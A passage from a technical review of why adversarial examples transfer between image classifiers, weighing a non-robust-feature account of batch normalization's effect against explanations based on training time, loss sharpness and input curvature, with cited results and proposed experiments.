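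The part of a perturbation that is specific to the surrogate may not consist of features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier and no pattern in the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the perturbed images, relabelled at random, reached only 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 62.0% for normal adversarial perturbations. If BN mainly adds such quirks, it would still make attacks more specific to the surrogate, but not through non-robust features, which have to predict the label.

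Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such quirks are by checking whether an adversarial example also changes the average output of four networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random initialization. For an ordinary ResNet50 at a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful examples changed this output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes involved. At 8/255, the share was only 0.2%. Quirks of a single set of weights therefore probably don't explain poor transfer at large budgets. Features specific to an architecture could still explain it, because all five networks had the same architecture.

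### What the normalizer comparison adds

Very little of this evidence compares networks with and without BN. The exception is the test by Benz and colleagues of how well images altered to imitate another class carry over between VGG16 networks with different normalizers, which they repeated with adversarially trained networks. These are the average rates at which the other four networks gave the intended class:

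| Network used to change the images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| Batch | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Layer | 56.3% | 73.2% |
| Group | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Instance | 36.6% | 60.4% |

BN's 21-point disadvantage disappears under adversarial training, as would be expected if the disadvantage came from non-robust features that adversarial training discards. Group normalization fits this explanation less well because it gains only about 8 points and remains 16 behind the network without normalization. Something other than non-robust features must therefore also affect how well these images transfer. In the second column, the networks receiving the images are adversarially trained too, so the improvement isn't due to the source network alone.

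Benz and colleagues use these figures, and the results of their transfer attacks, as further evidence that BN makes networks rely on non-robust features. They can infer this only by assuming that non-robust features transfer worse. Using BN's effect on features to explain the same measurements would therefore be circular without an independent test of which features the networks use.

If BN made all networks rely on the same extra non-robust features, a surrogate with BN should be the best choice against targets with BN. Galloway and colleagues found that such a surrogate did relatively better against those targets, but the surrogate without BN was still more effective every time. Most of the extra features would therefore have to differ from one BN network to the next.

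Existing methods could test this. One could compute adversarial examples on matched ResNet50 networks with and without BN, relabel them as Ilyas and colleagues did, and train several other architectures on each set. If BN adds features that are useful but specific to one network, those architectures should learn less from the BN network's examples, while new copies of the BN network should learn from them well. If even the copies learned little, the extra vulnerability would look more like a collection of quirks than a set of useful features. All the networks trained on these examples should have BN or another reliable aid to training, so that a failure to start learning isn't mistaken for a difference in features.

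## Rival explanations from training time and loss geometry

The feature explanation depends on BN adding patterns that predict the label but that few other networks use. Two rival explanations don't require such patterns. One attributes differences in transfer to the surrogate's training time and learning rate, and the other to the curvature of its loss. Researchers developed both to explain transfer in general and rarely varied BN, so most of the evidence bears on BN only indirectly.

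### Early stopping

Benz and colleagues attacked five target models with perturbations from a ResNet18 saved at different points in its training. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer rose sharply in the first epochs and then declined gradually. They had expected this because they believed that networks learn robust features first.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, had already found the same pattern. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved each network after every epoch. With a budget of about 13/255, I-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet18 left a GoogLeNet with 35.4% accuracy, while examples from the best intermediate epoch left it with 5.6%. When they attacked one ResNet18 with another, surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 did best against almost every stage of the target's training, not just against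 half-trained targets. On ImageNet the gains were smaller, and a MobileNetV2 surrogate gained practically nothing.

Miller and Vosoughi divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 30 and 60, so their best epochs lie around the first drop. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, showed that the two are connected. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with drops at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, transfer from this model peaked between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained five more surrogates, each with a single drop, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the drop every time, although the peak was smaller when the drop came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

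Long training therefore doesn't harm transfer by itself. If a network moved from robust to non-robust features simply because it trained for more epochs, transfer should have fallen even when the learning rate stayed constant. The feature account could still hold if a network needs a low learning rate to fit fine, fragile patterns. The brief gain in transfer after the learning rate drops could then come from the jump in accuracy that usually follows the drop, and the later decline from the fragile patterns.

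Gubri and colleagues also tested the feature account directly, using the altered CIFAR-10 datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained one surrogate on mostly robust features and another on mostly non-robust ones. They reasoned that if non-robust features gradually replace robust ones, transfer should fall over time for the first surrogate and rise for the second. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked after the learning rate dropped, and then it declined. This test is fairly weak because, as Benz and colleagues point out, the non-robust dataset also contains robust features. Gubri and colleagues left out the two purely non-robust datasets because training on them was unstable.

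The reverse experiment is more convincing. A surrogate trained on ordinary images attacked four targets, one trained on the robust dataset and three on non-robust datasets, including the two pure ones. The same early epoch worked best against all four. If surrogates learn more non-robust features late in training, the late surrogate should have done better against targets that use only those features.

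This result makes it unlikely that early stopping works by favouring robust features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that BN adds features specific to one network, because a fully trained surrogate could share fewer features with other networks, whether robust or not. Gubri and colleagues describe such a surrogate's representation as too specific.

### Sharpness over the weights

Gubri and colleagues explain the decline by the sharpness of the low points that training finds in the loss. A low point is sharp if a small change in the network's weights raises the loss a lot. They measured sharpness with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, using its largest eigenvalue for the sharpest direction and its trace for all directions together. Both fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly while transfer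 declined.

Gubri and colleagues picture the network bouncing between the sides of a valley in the loss surface while the learning rate is high, descending after the rate drops, and finally settling into a narrow hole. In the first version of their paper, they tested for bouncing by estimating, at every fourth training step, whether the step overshot the lowest point in its direction. Steps overshot more in the five epochs before each drop in the learning rate than in the epochs just after it.

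A correlation in time doesn't make sharpness the cause, so they also trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Transfer was best when SAM kept the loss low within a radius of 0.3 around the weights, six times the usual value. These are average success rates over ten targets, in percent, for ResNet-50 surrogates and a budget of 4/255:

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
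|---|---|---|
| Standard, to the end | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 |
| Adversarial, with a very small budget | 49.7 | 62.5 |
| SAM with a large radius | 48.8 | 85.5 |

Transfer from SAM surrogates either kept improving until the end of training or levelled off, so these surrogates didn't need early stopping. SAM's large radius lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 67.9%, which means a better fit to the data can't explain their advantage. Regularization in general doesn't explain it either, since stronger weight decay made transfer worse.

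Results for individual targets suggest that adversarial training does more than flatten the loss over the weights. In the first version, SAM beat slight adversarial training against VGG19 (58.2% to 48.1%) and against the four ResNet-family targets. But slight adversarial training did better against a vision transformer (17.4% to 4.0%).

Applying this account to BN runs into a measurement problem. Since BN cancels the scale of the weights just before it, $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating twice gives

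$$\nabla^2L(cw)=\frac{1}{c^2}\,\nabla^2L(w)$$

so doubling the weights leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the measured sharpness by four. The sudden fall after a learning-rate drop can't come from this, because the size of the weights changes only gradually. A comparison between networks with and without BN, however, would mean little without a correction for scale, and Gubri and colleagues report no such comparison.

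### Curvature around the image

Miller and Vosoughi studied a different loss landscape, the loss as a function of the image. For four of their five architectures, the curvature of this landscape had a local minimum at the best epoch for transfer. The exception was MobileNetV2, which also gained the least from early stopping.

They also measured gradient similarity, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of surrogate and target on the same images. It rose sharply after the first learning-rate drop, but in many cases it barely fell afterwards, even though transfer got worse. Falling similarity therefore can't account for the whole decline, and increasing curvature could account for the rest. A regression on similarity and curvature, with a constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. (The p-values are tiny, but neighbouring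 epochs of one training run are hardly independent observations.)

Momentum offers another check. MI-FGSM is supposed to help an attack get past small local peaks in the surrogate's loss, so it should help more when the loss is more curved. Miller and Vosoughi found that it did, with an average correlation of 0.86 across epochs. The transfer tests of Benz and colleagues make the same check possible for BN. These are the points that momentum added to the average success of I-FGSM, leaving out white-box cells:

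| Surrogate | With BN | Without BN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 8.2 | −0.3 |

Momentum helped the surrogate with BN more in all four cases, as the curvature account predicts. However, the surrogates without BN had little room to improve in the last three rows. The VGG19 comparison does not have this problem, but its difference is only 3.6 points.

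Curvature could in principle produce both of BN's effects with no features involved. Suppose a surrogate's loss is

$$L=u+0.1\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sin(30\,v_i)$$

where $u$ is a direction that also raises the loss of other networks and the $v_i$ are directions that matter only to this one. Moving every $v_i$ by about 0.05 raises the loss by 10, although the whole move has a length of only about 0.5. A move of the same length along $u$ raises it by 0.5. The network is very easy to attack directly, but an attack that follows its gradient spends most of a small budget where no other network is affected. If the ripples were a hundredth as high, the gradient would point almost entirely along $u$. The ripples needn't predict the label, so they aren't features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

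### Robust surrogates

Adversarial training changes both the features and the curvature, so the success of robust surrogates fits either account. Benz and colleagues compared two ordinary ResNet50 surrogates with two adversarially trained ones, which both had BN. Over all six ImageNet targets, the average success rate under I-FGSM was 97.5% for the surrogate trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and 90.3% for the ordinary one without BN. The averages below again leave out the ResNet50 target:

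| Attack | Ordinary, BN | Ordinary, no BN | Robust ($\ell_2$), BN | Robust ($\ell_\infty$), BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.1 | 88.7 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 79.4 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| DI-FGSM | 89.4 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 90.7 |
| TI-FGSM | 72.8 | 90.1 | 97.4 | 95.1 |

A network with BN can evidently still be an excellent surrogate. The robust surrogates lose their advantage under DI-FGSM, where the ordinary network without BN does slightly better than either of them. Against VGG19, even the ordinary surrogate with BN (96.9%) beats the $\ell_2$-robust one (91.9%).

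In targeted attacks, the best amount of robustness depends on the target model and the attack's loss function, so "a little robustness" describes it only loosely. Springer and colleagues found that ResNet50 surrogates trained with a budget of about 0.1 worked best against convolutional targets, while larger budgets worked better against transformers. Success against CLIP, a transformer that learned to match images with captions, rose from 0.4% with an ordinary surrogate to 11.2% at a budget of 0.1 and 26.7% at a budget of 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the surrogate trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 even against the convolutional VGG16 (69.3% versus 59.4%), the reverse of the order found with Springer and colleagues' preferred loss.

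Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether robust networks are also dangerous to one another. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and selected four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. These are the targets' average accuracies under a momentum attack with a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
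|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, and far stronger ones on targets that were also adversarially trained. They were trained with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, so these results don't contradict the finding that too much robustness weakens a surrogate. The ordinary networks used public weights, and their training probably differed in other ways, including data augmentation, which could explain some of the six-point gap on ordinary targets.

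Awad and colleagues favour an explanation based on features. They mapped which pixels most influenced each network's prediction. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feathers and background. They conclude that robust networks share meaningful features. But they compute these maps from gradients, and a network whose gradient changes less from point to point would probably produce a tidier map anyway. They didn't measure curvature, so we can't tell from the maps whether features or loss geometry is the better explanation.

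### Smoothness and gradient similarity

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied dual BN, explain why transfer rises and then falls as the surrogate's training budget grows. They define smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over images. A smaller value means a smoother loss.

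Adversarial training makes this value smaller. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus the most that an allowed perturbation can add. If the gradient at the training image is close to zero and the largest eigenvalue is $\lambda$, that addition is about

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\epsilon^2$$

Training therefore penalizes curvature, and a larger budget penalizes it more. Zhang and colleagues found that small budgets smoothed the loss rapidly, but beyond a certain budget there was little curvature left to remove. The similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary targets declined steadily as the budget grew. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, while larger budgets reduce similarity further with little gain in smoothness. They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial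 images differ in distribution from the ordinary images on which the targets trained.

Data augmentation shows that smoothness isn't sufficient. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less confident answers, gave smoother surrogates on both of their datasets, but it reduced gradient similarity and made transfer much worse. These are some of their success rates against VGG16 at a budget of 8/255:

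| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Label smoothing, mildest setting | 44.8% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM and a penalty on the input Jacobian | 96.6% | 76.6% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the image. Penalties on the input derivatives improved smoothness most, while SAM better preserved gradient similarity. Combining the two worked best, as expected if smoothness and similarity contribute separately.

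The same two factors can explain why removing BN from Galloway and colleagues' VGG11 surrogate improved transfer far less to targets with BN than to unnormalized ones. Removing BN makes the loss more linear around each image, which should improve transfer to any target. It probably also makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of a network with BN, which would cancel part of the gain against those targets. Nobody seems to have measured gradient similarity for these pairs of surrogate and target, so this explanation is a conjecture.

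### Two bounds that seem to disagree

The theorem that Dong and colleagues used says that smoother networks put a lower ceiling on transfer. Zhang and colleagues have a theorem in which a smoother surrogate makes transfer more likely. For an effective attack on accurate networks, it has the form

$$P(\text{transfer})\ge C-k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, $k$ is positive, and $C$ grows as the surrogate becomes smoother. The curvature enters $C$ after division by the length of the gradient. Local input gradient similarity (LIGS) depends on a similar ratio, so the property that BN worsens is close to the one in the theorem.

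The two results don't conflict, because one is an upper limit on transfer and the other a lower limit. Smoothing can raise the lower limit and reduce the upper one at the same time, while actual transfer moves in either direction between them. The results also treat the two networks differently. Dong and colleagues' upper limit depends on the larger gradient and the stronger curvature of the pair. If an attacker smooths a surrogate that is already smoother than its target, both larger values still come from the target and the upper limit doesn't change. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for that theorem and identical gradient directions, halving the gradient and curvature of both networks lowers the upper limit from 67% to 36%, but halving them in the surrogate alone leaves it at 67%.

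A defender can therefore reduce the transfer of attacks among a group of networks by smoothing all of them, while an attacker who smooths only the surrogate makes its attacks transfer better. Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast between their work and the earlier work on which they based their theorem. That earlier work tried to suppress transfer from both the surrogate and the target side.

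Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, bound an adversarial example's expected loss on the target (low when the attack succeeds) by the sum of its loss on a set of surrogates, the sharpness of that loss, and the difference between the surrogates and possible targets. Here, sharpness is measured around the adversarial example, so an attacker can reduce it by choosing a better perturbation, without retraining any network. The theory treats surrogates as draws from a distribution of networks, so it explains little about a single surrogate with or without BN.

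### Smooth over the weights, curved over the images

Benz and colleagues find that BN makes the loss less linear, but they also cite 2018 work by Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, who argued that BN speeds up training by making the loss smoother. Both can be true, because the loss depends on the weights and on the image. The smoothing argument is about varying the weights with the data fixed, while LIGS is computed by varying the image with the trained weights fixed.

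A layer with one weight shows how far apart the two can be. Let its input $x$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $w$ be positive. Without BN it outputs $wx$. With BN and $\beta=0$, it outputs

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{wx-wm}{ws}=\gamma\,\frac{x-m}{s}$$

The weight cancels, so the loss is flat as a function of $w$, but its curvature in $x$ is $(\gamma/s)^2$ times its curvature in $z$. With $\gamma=1$ and $s=0.1$, that factor is 100. A real layer has many weights and BN cancels only their common scale, so the loss is never completely flat in the weights. Still, a loss can be smooth over the weights without being smooth over the image.

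The loss's smoothness over the weights is connected to its smoothness over the input, since each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, but the connection seems weak in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that regularizing the loss over the weights made it only slightly and unreliably smoother over the image. SAM therefore probably trains good surrogates more because of gradient similarity than because it makes the loss smoother around the image.

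A second contradiction is harder to dismiss. If BN smooths the loss over the weights, and flat regions of the weights make better surrogates, then BN should improve transfer, not reduce it. One possible answer is that the smoothing argument is about the steps taken during training, while Gubri and colleagues' argument is about where training ends. Easier steps might even help a network reach a deep, narrow minimum. But no one seems to have compared the sharpness of the minima that matched networks reach with and without BN, which would require correcting for scale. For now, sharpness over the weights explains the effect of early stopping fairly well, but not the effect of BN. Curvature over the image is the more serious rival to the feature account, because Benz and colleagues have shown that BN changes this curvature.

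### Covariate shift or smoothing

Benz and colleagues link BN's effect on features to the way it helps training, so the reason it helps training matters here. Ioffe and Szegedy credited BN with reducing internal covariate shift, their name for the drift in each layer's inputs. Santurkar and colleagues denied that this matters and argued that BN helps by smoothing the loss. In 2020, Awais, Iqbal and Bae defended the explanation based on internal covariate shift.

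Benz and colleagues compared the two explanations by repeating the measurements behind the smoothing argument, which track how much the loss and its gradient vary along a training step. On a ResNet18, only BN made the gradient clearly more stable. Layer, group and instance normalization did not, and in another network any improvement they made was much smaller than BN's. Yet all four normalizers lower LIGS. If a smoother loss over the weights caused the shift towards fragile features, the other three should have caused a much smaller shift.

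They also point to their finding that skip connections, which stabilize training too, hardly change LIGS in the end. They argue that the common feature of the four normalizers is that they reduce covariate shift. The researchers therefore lean towards that explanation, but say they don't consider the matter settled.

That caution is justified because the case for covariate shift rests largely on elimination, and normalizers have other things in common, such as cancelling the scale of the weights before them. The argument also assumes that one mechanism both speeds up training and makes the network fragile. But BN could speed up training by smoothing the loss over the weights and, for an unrelated reason, make the loss more curved over the image.

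### Where the accounts predict different results

Most existing experiments fit both accounts, partly because using a fragile feature can itself make the loss more curved. Some experiments with matched surrogates, one with BN and one without, could separate them:

| Experiment | If BN adds non-robust features | If BN mainly adds curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Attack targets trained only on non-robust features | The surrogate with BN does better | The surrogate without BN does better |
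| Average each gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image | The gap between the surrogates remains | The gap shrinks |
| Train the surrogate with BN until its LIGS matches the other's | The gap remains unless its features also change | The gap closes |
| Keep training the surrogate without BN after the learning rate drops | Transfer declines little, because it learns few non-robust features | Transfer declines if its loss becomes more curved |

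The first experiment copies Gubri and colleagues' design, but it tests only the simple version of the feature account. If BN's extra features are specific to one network, they won't help against other targets, and the surrogate without BN could produce more transferable perturbations under either account. The targets would also need BN or another reliable training aid.

Averaging the gradient over small random changes to the image is a better test of the revised version, because it doesn't change the surrogate's weights or features. The averaging would cancel rapid fluctuations in the loss, but it would hardly affect a feature that the network uses in a nearly linear way, even if no other network used it. The noise has to be wide enough to cover the fluctuations but small compared with the attack budget.

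Gubri and colleagues found that, on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, smoothing the gradient around each image raised the attack success rate of an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate from 17.8% to 24.9%. Retraining the surrogate with SAM raised it to 48.8%, and combining the two raised it to 59.4%. Curvature close to the image therefore seems to explain only a small part of why the ordinary surrogate transfers poorly. The same may hold for the gap between surrogates with and without BN. If so, most of that gap must come from the broader direction of their gradients, which is where a difference in features would appear.
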